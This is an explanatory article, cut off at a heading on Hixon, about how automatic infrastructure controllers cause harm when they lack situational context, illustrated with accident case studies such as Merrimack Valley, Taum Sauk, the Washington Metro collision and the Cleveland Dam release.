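# Automated infrastructure decisions made without human context: how missing situational understanding causes harm

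## Automatic control and what it means for a controller to lack context

In automatic control, equipment regulates a physical process without waiting for a person to decide. Much modern infrastructure depends on it. Automatic equipment disconnects faulty power lines, moves dam gates, doses drinking water, stops trains and drives some cars. A controller is the device or program that reads measurements and gives commands. Some controllers follow fixed rules, some compute the best action by optimisation, and some follow a policy learned from data.

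A controller can cause harm even when every part works as intended, if it fails to account for a fact that should have changed its action. Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in September 1993 in a crosswind on a wet runway. Because reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, its software held back the thrust reversers and other braking devices until readings showed that the aircraft was on the ground. Thomas (2018) gives the thresholds as 6.3 tons of load on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of 72 knots. The aircraft came down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The software worked as specified, but the wheel brakes stayed off for 4 seconds and the thrust reversers for 9, by which point the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the load threshold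 to 2 tons.

### The control loop

All such systems share a basic arrangement, the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes it roughly as follows. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the result to the controller. The controller compares the result with a set point, which is the value it is set to hold or the threshold at which it acts, and uses its rule to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The process changes, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats.

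In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) argues that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a model of the process. The model, which is easy to overlook, is whatever the controller takes the state of the process to be. A thermostat's model consists of the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a rule or two about how temperature changes, while air traffic control needs a model with many variables. Often nobody has written the model down, and it is only implied by the rule the controller acts on.

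Suppose a dam holds back a 500,000-square-metre lake and has a gate that is either shut or fully open. A pipe always releases 5 cubic metres of water a second into the river below. With the gate open, the total flow is 55 cubic metres a second. A controller reads the lake's level from a gauge and follows a rule with two set points. It opens the gate when the level reaches 100.10 metres above sea level and shuts it when the level falls back to 100.00.

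After rain, streams bring in 30 cubic metres a second, so with the gate shut the lake gains 25 every second. The layer between the two set points holds 500,000 × 0.10 = 50,000 cubic metres and fills in 50,000 ÷ 25 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Then the gate opens, the lake loses 25 cubic metres a second, and the gate shuts 33 minutes later. This is good control as measured by the lake's level, which stays between the set points.

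In the river, meanwhile, the flow has jumped elevenfold. Half a kilometre below the dam is a gravel bar where people fish. At 5 cubic metres a second it is dry, and at 55 a metre of fast water covers it within minutes. The controller has no input that would differ between an empty bar and a bar with six people on it. (The danger is real, as a deadly release at Cleveland Dam in British Columbia showed in 2020.)

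Opening the gate gradually would have protected those people with little effect on the lake level. If the gate opened in ten equal steps, three minutes apart, inflow would exceed release for the first twelve minutes. This would add 9,000 cubic metres, and the lake would rise another 1.8 centimetres before it began to fall. The water would reach the feet of the people on the bar early enough for them to walk off. A rule that always opened the gate this way would protect them without any sensor in the river.

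A real gate of this sort would usually be controlled by a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads inputs, applies stored logic and switches outputs. On power grids, protective relays do much of the fast work by tripping a line when electrical readings cross a set point. To trip something is to disconnect it or shut it down automatically, to protect equipment or people. NIST notes that relays mostly act on local programming, without instructions from a control centre. Engineers call the remote supervision of such devices SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A SCADA system collects readings from distant sites at intervals of, say, 5 or 60 seconds, displays them to an operator, and sends back commands and new set points. NIST regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations, but acknowledges that people often cannot act fast or regularly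 enough to do the controlling themselves.

Remote operators depend on the same sensors as the controller. Operators who stood beside mechanical equipment could feel its heat and vibration and hear it run. Leveson points out that even the flicker of a gauge needle in a train cab showed that the valves were moving, the gauge was connected, and the pointer was free. Remote and electronic controls removed most of this information. Designers then had to work out in advance what operators would need to know under all conditions, and if they had not foreseen a situation, they were unlikely to have foreseen what information operators would need in it.

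### Missing context and its neighbours

Context here means the facts about a particular situation that affect which action is right, including who is affected and what people intend. A controller lacks context when it neither measures nor allows for in its rule a fact that would change the right action. The gate that opens in steps still doesn't measure whether people are on the bar, but its rule allows for them, so it no longer lacks context for that danger.

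Let *y* be everything the controller reads, including past readings, and let *f* be its rule, so that its command is *f*(*y*). Suppose two situations produce identical readings, but the gravel bar is empty in one and has people on it in the other. The command must be the same in both. If some action is acceptable in both situations, such as opening in steps, a better *f* can select it. If no action is acceptable in both, every possible *f* is wrong in at least one of them, and more computing power does not help. The controller then needs another input, or somebody has to step in.

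Four other causes of harm look similar, and the boundaries are not always sharp.

Replacing the broken part fixes a component failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in designs, recounts the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, which is harder to classify because it involved false sensor signals. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers expected these sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, and new ones would have done the same, so this was not a component failure. The software lacked context because its requirements omitted the fact that a signal at that moment did not mean touchdown.

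In a cyberattack, somebody wants the controller to go wrong. Leveson and Thomas, analysing an automatic aircraft brake, list two reasons why the reported wheel speed might be too low after landing: the wheels are hydroplaning, or an adversary is feeding in a false value. The controller gets the same number either way. An independent measurement of whether the aircraft is on the ground might help in both cases, but an attacker may look for a way around it. It therefore makes sense to keep deliberate deception as a separate category, even where it exploits the same weakness.

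A controller can also cause harm because its objective is badly chosen. A gate controller that has a perfect count of the people on the bar but gives no weight to their safety has a bad objective, not a lack of information. Another of the handbook's cases involves both problems. In a planned test, a navy pilot was to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Hitting the target is the right aim in combat, but it was wrong here because this was a test. Yet a program built only to hit targets would have made the same choice even if its inputs had included that fact. The software needed both the fact and an objective that took it into account.

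Operator inattention means that the information was there and the person did not take it up. The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 looks like an example at first. During a restart, operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this description misses most of the explanation. The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. Their displays did not give the rate at which the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect local hotspots. Everyone, designers included, took it for granted that the chemicals involved could not react with each other. More alert operators might have stopped sooner, but they would have been watching screens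 without the most important number on them. (Operators can also lose track of a process because automation normally runs it for them, which is a different problem again.)

In all of these cases, investigators can nearly always name some fact after an accident that would have changed the action, so the label "missing context" is easy to apply in hindsight. The label identifies a gap, but determining whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen that gap, or had the resources to close it, requires separate evidence.

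### What awareness would mean for a machine

In research on human operators, Endsley's *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (1995) argued that situation awareness requires a person to project what comes next as well as be aware of what is going on. Her model has three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, each of which depends on those below it. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* illustrates them with a plant operator, who perceives the temperatures on the panel, combines the readings to understand what is happening, and predicts how things will develop if nobody acts.

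Endsley's levels describe people, so they need some translation to fit a machine. A machine can be said to perceive a fact if one of its inputs varies with that fact. By that test, the gate controller perceives the lake level but not the anglers. Comprehending would mean combining inputs to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A reading of 100.10 metres can come from rain, from wind piling water up against the gauge, or from a release at another dam upstream. The gate's rule responds to all three in the same way, though inputs from a wind gauge and a data link would distinguish them.

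Machines can be very good at the level of projection. With the gate shut after rain, the lake rises 18 centimetres an hour, and a one-line program can forecast when it will reach any given height. A better program could forecast the lake's height to the centimetre for a whole day and still have no input from the river. Engineers usually settle what a machine can perceive when they choose its inputs, whereas a gatekeeper who can predict the lake's height can also look out of the window and notice something that nobody listed as part of the job.

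A machine can also act safely without all of Endsley's levels. The gate that opens in steps is safe for people on the bar even though it doesn't perceive them, because its designers did the perceiving and projecting in advance. This works as long as the river stays within the design conditions, the range of situations for which they wrote the rule.

### Accidents as control problems

Traditional safety engineering looks for parts that might fail and for the chains of failures that might follow. Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when the controls meant to keep a system within its limits are inadequate, whether or not any part fails. On Leveson's account, software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Most such losses stem from requirements that rest on a false assumption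 about the process or omit a state it could enter. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and stress that an AI, too, can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

Control typically fails because the process model stops matching the process. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for this mismatch: the controller receives wrong information, it misinterprets or ignores correct information, the information arrives late or never, or the design never provided for the information. The case of the anglers on the gravel bar is an example of the fourth. This kind of gap is hard to notice in operation because there is no signal whose absence could raise an alarm.

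The harm then comes through the controller's commands, which can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Judging whether a command is safe requires knowing the context. For example, automatic braking is necessary as an aircraft rolls out after landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff. Leveson and Thomas remark that engineers would never have put a command into the design if it were unsafe in every context.

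All four can happen at the invented gate with every part in working order. Take the command that holds the gate open.

- Not given: a gale pushes the lake towards the dam and away from the gauge on the far shore. The gauge correctly reads 100.04 metres where it stands, water spills over the low end of the dam, and the gate stays shut.
- Given when harmful: the level reaches 100.10 metres with anglers on the bar, and the gate opens at once.
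- Wrong timing or order: in dry weather, with 5 cubic metres a second coming in, a dam upstream announces a release that will raise the inflow to 120 in two hours. Opening the gate now would lower the lake by 72 centimetres in that time, enough to absorb the first hour and a half of the surge. The controller has no link to the other dam and does nothing until the level reaches 100.10 metres. Order can go wrong too, if a warning siren sounds only after the gate has moved.
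- Wrong duration: five minutes after the gate opens, somebody is clinging to a rock in the river. The lake has dropped 1.5 centimetres and the gate could safely shut for a while, but the rule keeps it open for another 28 minutes.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. That is plausible for commands, since a command is either present or absent and, if present, has a form, a start and a duration. No such proof covers the contexts, so an analyst still has to think of the gale and the person on the rock, and careful people miss such things. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where, before opening, an experienced team applied HAZOP, the process industry's usual method of hazard review. The review produced 436 actions, but the team did not identify the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when one of the units tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

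For infrastructure, the facts most worth looking for fall into four kinds, and a single accident can involve more than one.

One kind of context a controller can lack is what a reading means. Controllers often work from a proxy measurement, a reading used in place of the condition that matters. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Every car parked on a moving state ferry does this, and Leveson and Thomas report that the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

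Another is who is affected, which at the gate means the people on the gravel bar.

A controller may also have no information about what the rest of the system is doing. At Moerdijk, an automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. It did that job correctly, but it also trapped the gas that was building up in the reactor.

The last kind of context is what people intend. The navy pilot wanted to fire a dummy missile, but the software selected missiles by their position, not by whether they were dummies.

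## Measurements that stop representing the real condition

Almost every controller relies on proxy measurements, which are readings used in place of the condition that matters, because that condition is often spread over a wide area or hard to reach. For example, a gas company uses a gauge on one street main instead of a gauge in each customer's kitchen, because the pressure is usually the same in both places.

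An indirect measurement matches the real condition only while some physical arrangement links the two. A thermostat in the hall can control the heating of a whole house as long as the doors stay open. Suppose somebody closes the doors in winter while the hall's own radiator is cold. The thermostat correctly reads a falling temperature and calls for heat. The boiler warms every other room, but it never stops because the hall stays cold.

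A reading that has lost its link to the real condition is worse than an ordinary measuring error. Let *x* be the true condition, *r* the reading and *s* the set point. If the reading is off by a fixed amount *e*, so that *r* = *x* + *e*, the controller still brings *r* to *s*, and *x* settles at *s* − *e*. A thermostat that reads one degree low, for example, keeps the house steady at one degree too warm. But if *r* no longer depends on *x*, nothing the controller does can change the reading. If the reading stays below *s*, the controller turns the heating to full power and keeps it there. In both cases the controller's logic is sound, but its process model, meaning its estimate of the process's state, is wrong.

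### Merrimack Valley: sensing lines on a dead pipe

In September 2018, two gas regulators in Lawrence, Massachusetts, lost their link to the network they controlled. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes what happened in its final report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the utility company NiSource, ran a low-pressure network in Lawrence and two neighbouring towns. Gas in such a network reaches stoves and boilers at essentially the same pressure as in the street main, and the houses have no regulators of their own. Fourteen stations fed the network, cutting the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5. Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" as backup. Such a regulator opens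 when the pressure in the main falls and closes when it rises. It measures that pressure through a sensing line, a narrow pipe connecting it to the main.

The company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. By late 2016 the plastic main was in the ground and carrying gas, but the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station still ran to the cast-iron main. This did no harm for nearly two years because gas could flow between the two mains, so the pressure in the old one was a good proxy for the pressure in the network.

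Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, a crew working half a mile from the station closed the valves on a bypass pipe between the mains and then cut the pipe. The cast-iron main now had no supply, and its pressure began to fall. A drop of about 0.01 psi, roughly 2% of the normal pressure, was enough to make the regulators open further, according to NTSB's interim report, *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). In an intact loop, the extra gas would have restored the reading and the regulators would have partly closed again. Here the extra gas went into the plastic main, and the reading from the cast-iron main kept falling. Both regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into pipes and appliances built for 0.5 psi. The other 13 stations presumably closed down as the pressure rose, but their regulators could not remove gas from the system.

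Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in, and 22 people went to hospital. At 5:19 p.m. a pipefitter still measured 2.5 psi at a house near the work site, about five times the normal pressure. The NTSB later tested the regulators and found that they worked as designed. The crew had followed its written instructions.

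The people who had accurate pressure readings could not act on them in time. The crew had a gauge on the plastic main and saw the pressure climb within minutes, but the regulators were half a mile away. NiSource's monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. Its staff could monitor pressures but not operate valves, so they telephoned a technician. At 4:30, 33 minutes after the centre's system first recorded a rise, a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard a large volume of gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off.

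A person standing at the station with a gauge might have cut this to a few minutes. The NTSB's interim report stated that until about four years earlier Columbia Gas had required a technician to monitor any work that meant depressurising a main, and that the company did not explain why it phased this out. The final report is more cautious. One current and one former employee told investigators that staff from the department that maintained the regulators had sometimes helped in this way, at least five years before, but the NTSB found no document showing that such a policy or practice existed. NiSource denied that it had, after speaking to 18 employees and collecting sworn statements from them. Technicians probably did stand by on some jobs, since two people remembered it, but it is unknown whether this was ever a rule or why it stopped.

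### Taum Sauk: a level sensor that moved

At the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri, the measurements gradually stopped matching the real condition over several months, rather than instantly as at Merrimack Valley. The plant pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when power is cheap and releases it through turbines when demand is high. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so only a timely pump shutdown kept the water from going over the wall. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps ran too long. Water spilled over the wall and washed out the rock embankment beneath it, and about 5.4 million cubic metres poured through a state park and campground in about 25 minutes.

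*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) investigated the technical causes of the breach for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric plants. The reservoir's main sensors were pressure transducers deep in the water, which measured the pressure of the water above them. The pressure gives a sensor's depth, and adding the sensor's recorded height gives the water level. The result is correct only if the sensor stays at that height. If it rises by a metre, there is a metre less water above it, and the reported level is a metre too low.

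In 2004 the plant's owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to stop leaks. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the company didn't anchor the pipes that housed the sensors to the wall. Only two steel cables, fastened at top and bottom, guided the pipes. The flow from the pumps gradually pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors up.

The shutdown settings would have been safe if the readings had been accurate. The table gives heights in feet above sea level, as the plant's staff did (a foot is about 30 centimetres).

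| Height (feet) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1,592.0 | Reported level at which the first pump stops |
| 1,594.0 | Reported level at which the second pump stops |
| 1,594.2 | Reported level at which any pump still running stops |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest point of the wall, which had settled unevenly since 1963 |
| about 1,597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| about 1,597.6 | Upper backup probe |
| about 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |

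The second pump was set to stop when the water was 3 feet below the lowest point of the wall. But on 13 December, the day before the breach, a separate pressure gauge at the power plant indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. With an error of that size, a reported level of 1,594 feet means a true level of 1,598.2 feet, more than a foot above the low point. Water would then overflow the wall on any night when the pumps ran up to their settings.

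One pump shut down automatically at 4:39 a.m. An operator at a remote control centre stopped the last one by hand at 5:15, when the screen showed a level of 1,593.7. The operator had been instructed to stop it just before the level reached the automatic shutdown setting. Hendron and colleagues put the true peak at around 1,597.4 to 1,597.7, so the operator was relying on the same false reading as the controller and made no better decision.

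The backup probes did not depend on the transducers. Each was a piece of metal hung near the top of the reservoir that closed an electrical circuit when water reached it. The probes worked in every condition the investigators later tested, but both hung above the lowest point of the wall, so water would pour over one side of the reservoir before it touched them on the other. An engineer's email from October 2005 gave their positions as 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall. That was true of the wall next to the probes, which stood a foot higher than the lowest section. In effect, the height of the wall at one place had become a proxy for its height everywhere. The same email suggested that staff had chosen the positions so that ordinary waves would not cause false shutdowns. Presumably for a similar reason, somebody had also changed the logic so that both probes, rather than either one,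 had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. The investigators found no record of when or why anyone raised the probes to their final height.

Employees had seen warning signs. On 27 September 2005, two days after Hurricane Rita, they drove up to the reservoir when the controls indicated 1,596 feet and noticed wet patches on the wall. From the top of their vehicle, they found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. Their email does not describe water going over, though the wet patches suggest that some had splashed or spilled. They added 0.4 feet to the readings to compensate. By 7 October, staff had noticed that the sensor pipes were out of place, and they lowered the pump settings by 2 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls".

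Both corrections treated *e* as a constant, but it could still change because the pipes were loose and the pumps pushed on them every night. On the evening of 13 December, with both pumps running, the reported level stayed flat for about 12 minutes when it should have risen by about 2 feet. Hendron and colleagues think the most logical explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water. A program that compared the reading with the known pumping rate could have detected the problem that evening, but the controller had no such check.

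### The Washington Metro: a train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington, D.C., hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how the control system had stopped detecting the stationary train.

Metro divided its track into blocks and used an electrical signal to determine whether each was empty. A transmitter at one end of a block sent a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If a train was in the block, its wheels and axles connected the two rails and diverted the signal away from the receiver. The system therefore used the signal's arrival as a proxy for empty track. Most faults were harmless under this design. If a wire broke or a transmitter failed, no signal arrived, so the system treated the block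 as occupied and held trains back.

The design is unsafe if the receiver can pick up a convincing signal that the transmitter did not send through the rails. In the block near Fort Totten, the ageing electronics had begun to oscillate, producing a false signal that resembled the real one. For five days, the system had failed to detect almost every train that entered the block. None of those trains had stopped with its whole length inside the block, so the system soon detected each one in the next block.

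Train 214 entered slowly, at about 25 miles an hour, because of congestion ahead. When the system stopped detecting the train, it no longer sent a speed command, and by design a train without a speed command stops. Train 214 stopped entirely within the 738-foot block. The train behind, number 112, had also been ordered to stop. After 39 seconds the block ahead appeared clear, and the system ordered train 112 to proceed at 55 miles an hour. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train from train 112's operator. She applied the emergency brake when she saw it, but there was not enough distance left to stop.

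This is a less clear example than the other two, since a component malfunctioned and new electronics would have fixed it. It belongs here because of how the rest of the system handled the false signal. The NTSB notes that the rule for computing speed commands did not use trains' locations from a moment earlier. The system detected Train 214 in one block, then in the next, and then lost it before it appeared in the block beyond. A train can't disappear from the track, so the past readings were enough to show that something was wrong. In the notation of the previous section, "empty track" and "undetected train" gave the same current reading but different histories, and a better rule *f* could have distinguished them without any new sensor.

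Software at the control centre looked for such patterns, but it ran separately from the system that sent speed commands, and its alarms were close to useless. It generated about 3,000 alarms a week for blocks that wrongly appeared vacant. When a train disappeared from every block and did not reappear within 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the screen without an alarm. Designers had added this feature to remove "ghost" trains, false images that flickering track circuits produced more than 1,000 times a week, but the software could not distinguish these from real trains that the sensors had lost.

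### Sandy, Utah: fluoride without water

Many water utilities inject chemicals into drinking water as it flows past, so the right dose depends on the flow and is zero when no water is moving. In February 2019, a pump at an idle well in Sandy, Utah, injected fluoride concentrate into the city's pipes. Deseret News reports that the pump injected 14 gallons (53 litres) of concentrated acid and that the well had not run since July 2016. Residents had stomach pains and cramps, and the acid corroded some household pipes.

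Officials first blamed a power cut. A later engineering review, summarised in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020), identified two main causes. During a computer upgrade at the well, the dosing pump was on its manual setting. A flow switch, which was supposed to prevent dosing when conditions were wrong, was giving a false indication that happened to keep the pump off. When somebody cleared an unrelated communication alarm, the flow-switch alarm also cleared and the pump started.

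Only the state of an alarm kept acid out of the pipes, and that state could change without any change in the flow of water. The evidence is weaker here than for the other accidents because it comes from newspaper summaries that conflict. The Salt Lake Tribune calls the switch faulty, while Deseret News reports that it was stuck but that the review found no indication of a fault. If the switch was broken, this was partly a component failure. Even so, letting one reset remove a safeguard unrelated to the alarm being reset would still have been a poor arrangement.

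### The objection that people caused these accidents

A critic could say that people simply made mistakes, and that talk of proxies obscures this. The NTSB seems to agree. It found that the probable cause at Merrimack Valley was weak engineering management at Columbia Gas, which let a crew abandon the old main before anyone had moved the sensing lines. It ruled out the condition of the regulators as a factor.

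The engineer who planned the work relied mainly on a digital map that did not include sensing lines, although paper records in the same operations centre did. The department that maintained the regulators took no part in the project's reviews, because its signature was optional. In an October 2016 email, a construction leader wrote that the lines would eventually have to move, but there is no sign that anyone issued a work order to move them. By 2018, nearly all the project's staff had changed.

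After a crew in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line in 2014, Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, issued a notice warning that a regulator would open too far if its line broke, or if something left the "control line isolated from the regulator it is controlling". But the precautions in the notice applied only to digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

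One omission in a work plan left the sensing lines on a dead pipe and led to house fires across three towns. The NTSB named as a contributing cause a network "designed and operated without adequate overpressure protection". A working relief valve on the plastic main would have vented the excess gas, causing a smell but not the fires.

Earlier accidents support this reading. In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, a different company isolated a section of cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached. The regulators opened and sent too much pressure to more than 750 customers' lines. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore away a sensing line, the regulator responded the same way, and 12 buildings were destroyed. The mistake in El Paso was nearly identical to the one in Lawrence 41 years later. The one in Centralia was quite different, but in all three places the regulators' response led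 to fires. Better management at any one company would have left the others exposed. The NTSB concluded from this record that sensing lines and regulators alone were not the best way to prevent such accidents. It asked the federal pipeline safety agency to require protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat.

The objection is about half right for the Washington Metro. The NTSB named two probable causes, the failed electronics and the transit authority's failure to use a test it already had. The authority had developed the test after two near-collisions in 2005, also caused by undetected trains, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed had heard of it. However, a study of possible collisions that the authority commissioned in 1980 had left out train control failures, so the gap in the design predated the lapse in maintenance.

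The objection is strongest at Taum Sauk. Staff there knew two months before the breach that the readings were too low, and they knew why. They could have kept the reservoir well below the wall until somebody had fixed the pipes. The controller lacked a fact that the company had, and a reasonable person would put more of the blame on the decision to keep pumping than on the design of the controller. (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul had a mandate to find technical causes, so the absence of management from their conclusions proves little.)

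In most of these cases, therefore, "missing context" and "human error" are both part of the explanation. Someone's error left the system without a fact it needed, and the error did so much damage because that fact was missing. The choice between the two explanations matters mainly for deciding what to fix. Better planning has to succeed on every job, and NiSource had 732 low-pressure networks on which to get it right. A protective device also works when planning fails. After the accident NiSource took both approaches, mapping the sensing lines at all its low-pressure regulators and beginning to install automatic pressure-control equipment on every low-pressure network.

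### Redundant sensors and independent limits

The Winthrop Avenue station had a backup, a monitor regulator that would take over if the worker regulator failed. The arrangement met federal rules, which required that no single incident, such as a vehicle crash or an explosion in the vault, disable both. But both sensing lines ran to the same cast-iron main. When the crew isolated that main, both regulators sensed the same falling pressure and opened, which engineers call a common mode failure.

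A shared weakness makes redundant sensors much less reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a sensor gives a false reading on 1 day in 100, and that a second one does so independently. Both are then wrong on 1 day in 10,000. Now suppose that on 1 day in 1,000 a single event, such as the loss of the pipe they all read, misleads every sensor of this type at once. The chance that both are wrong rises to about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, which is 11 times as high. Adding a third sensor on the same pipe lowers the chance that all are wrong to 0.001001, and adding a hundred more would not lower it below 0.001. On the day the crew cut the bypass in Lawrence, the shared event was certain to happen, so the number of regulators made no difference.

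Taum Sauk had the same problem. Its controller averaged the readings of several transducers, three at first and two by December. Averaging helps when one instrument drifts by itself, but these sat in pipes that hung from the same cables and moved together, so averaging did not remove the error. The gauge at the power plant was much less precise, and its readings needed correction while the pumps were running. But it did not share the fault, so it was the better guide to the water level when the pumps were off.

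An independent pressure limit avoids the problem because it responds directly to the dangerous condition. In a simple relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut against the gas in the main. When the gas pushes harder than the spring, the disc opens and gas escapes. The valve doesn't depend on a sensing line to another pipe or on the regulators. A slam-shut valve cuts off the supply, and it gives the same protection if it measures pressure in the live network. If it had been fitted to the abandoned main, it would have been as useless as the monitor regulator. When Columbia Gas rebuilt the Merrimack Valley network, it put a regulator with its own overpressure protection at every customer's meter. The street mains now carry gas at a higher pressure, but one bad reading at a station is far less likely to endanger a whole town.

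An independent limit must also act before harm begins and be able to stop the process. The probes at Taum Sauk did not act in time. The monitoring centre in Ohio had an independent and accurate reading of the pressure in Merrimack Valley, but it could only respond by making a phone call.

Water systems have limits of this kind too. After a chemical overdose in the town of Spencer, Massachusetts, MWRA (2007), a water authority elsewhere in the state, described its own safeguards. It weighs the chemical going in and measures the acidity of the treated water with more than one analyser, connected to a control room that is always staffed. The analysers would show an overdose even if the weighing went wrong. The city of Sandy chose a cruder safeguard, which prevents a false reading from starting an idle pump. According to *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation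 continuing*, it unplugged every fluoride pump not in use and closed the valves on the discharge lines of idle wells.

For a reservoir, the equivalent is a spillway, a low section of wall that carries surplus water away safely. Some pumped-storage plants have one large enough to take everything the pumps can deliver. Hendron and colleagues found that in the mid-1960s only Taum Sauk and Colorado's Cabin Creek plant had no spillway on the upper reservoir. Operators once overfilled Cabin Creek as well, but its embankment held. It was built of cleaner, well-compacted rock and had a gentler slope.

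All these devices depend on a threshold that engineers can set in advance. A gas pressure of 2.5 psi is too high for any appliance on a low-pressure main, and water above the wall is always too high. The flow below a dam has no such threshold, because 55 cubic metres a second is deadly only when people are standing on the gravel bar.

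## People and uses the controller does not take into account

A controller can have accurate readings of everything it regulates but no data on the people its actions could endanger or on what people use a service for. On 1 October 2020, instruments at Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, British Columbia, tracked the lake, the spillway gate and the river below, but none could detect the people fishing there.

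### Cleveland Dam: a release into an occupied river

Cleveland Dam is 91 metres high and stores drinking water for the Vancouver region. Its owner, the regional authority Metro Vancouver, released surplus water mainly over a drum gate, a hollow steel gate 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall that floats in a chamber of water. When the chamber drains, the gate sinks and the lake pours over it. *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a case study reviewed by Metro Vancouver staff, describes large sandbars downstream where people fish, and a canyon with near-vertical walls up to about 40 metres high. Along many stretches of the canyon, nobody could climb out ahead of rising water.

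The river had caught people before. In CTV News' *Order to improve safety at Cleveland Dam apparently ignored*, the Squamish councillor Wilson Williams recalled a night in 1997 when he heard a roar, ran for the shore and saved himself by grabbing a rock. Global News (2020) reports that four anglers needed a helicopter rescue from a sandbar in June 2002, after the spillway opened by accident. (The case study dates the stranding of four anglers to 2001.)

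Metro Vancouver replaced the gate's mechanical controls with an automatic electronic system in 2002, and says an unplanned release occurred while it was commissioning that system. It then added a river gauge, duplicate measurements, internal alarms on the lake level and gate position, cameras and more signs. It also wrote lockout procedures, which physically prevent equipment from moving while employees are in the river channel, but the public had only the signs.

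The authority considered a public siren at the time and decided against it. Burnaby Now's *Metro Vancouver installing warning alarms following Cleveland Dam tragedy* reports that senior staff doubted an alarm could work "without annoying the public". CTV News' *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations* (2021) reports that outside safety reviews in 2009 and 2016 both recommended an audible alarm. There was still no alarm in 2020. In the wetter months the gate moved almost continuously to keep the lake level or the river flow steady, and nothing warned people downstream when it moved.

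Shortly before 1:40 p.m. on 1 October 2020, during maintenance, the gate unexpectedly began to sink. The river's flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and the gauge below the dam went from 1.8 to 4 metres. A witness on a platform above the river estimated that the water rose three metres in three minutes. Some people swam to shore, and two men pulled themselves up a cliff by its trees. The water swept at least five people downstream. Ryan Nickerson, 61, and his son Hugh, 27, died.

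A week later, Metro Vancouver announced that the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It dismissed three employees, and prosecutors later decided against charges. Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates* do not explain the programming error, so an outsider cannot tell whether the program lacked information about the maintenance work or contained a wrong command.

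The error, whatever it was, explains only why the gate opened. The release was deadly because people were in the river and had no warning, and a release with another cause would have been deadly for the same reason. WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety regulator, had traced one of the earlier releases to a valve that dropped open. Correcting the program in 2020 removed one way for the gate to open by accident, as replacing the mechanical controls had done 18 years before, but neither repair would protect people in the river if the gate opened for some other reason.

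A siren that started when the gate began to move might not have saved everyone, because people close to the dam would have had little time before the water arrived. People further down would have had longer. Metro Vancouver later installed an emergency override for the gate, though the gate's controller still has no input for people. By April 2022 it also had seven linked public alarms along the river. It then commissioned a year-long study of where, when and how people use the river, and modelled the flow to find the places where rising water would strand them. According to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program*, a permanent evacuation system with sirens and lights at those places should be complete in 2027.

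### Hixon: the same 24 seconds for every vehicle

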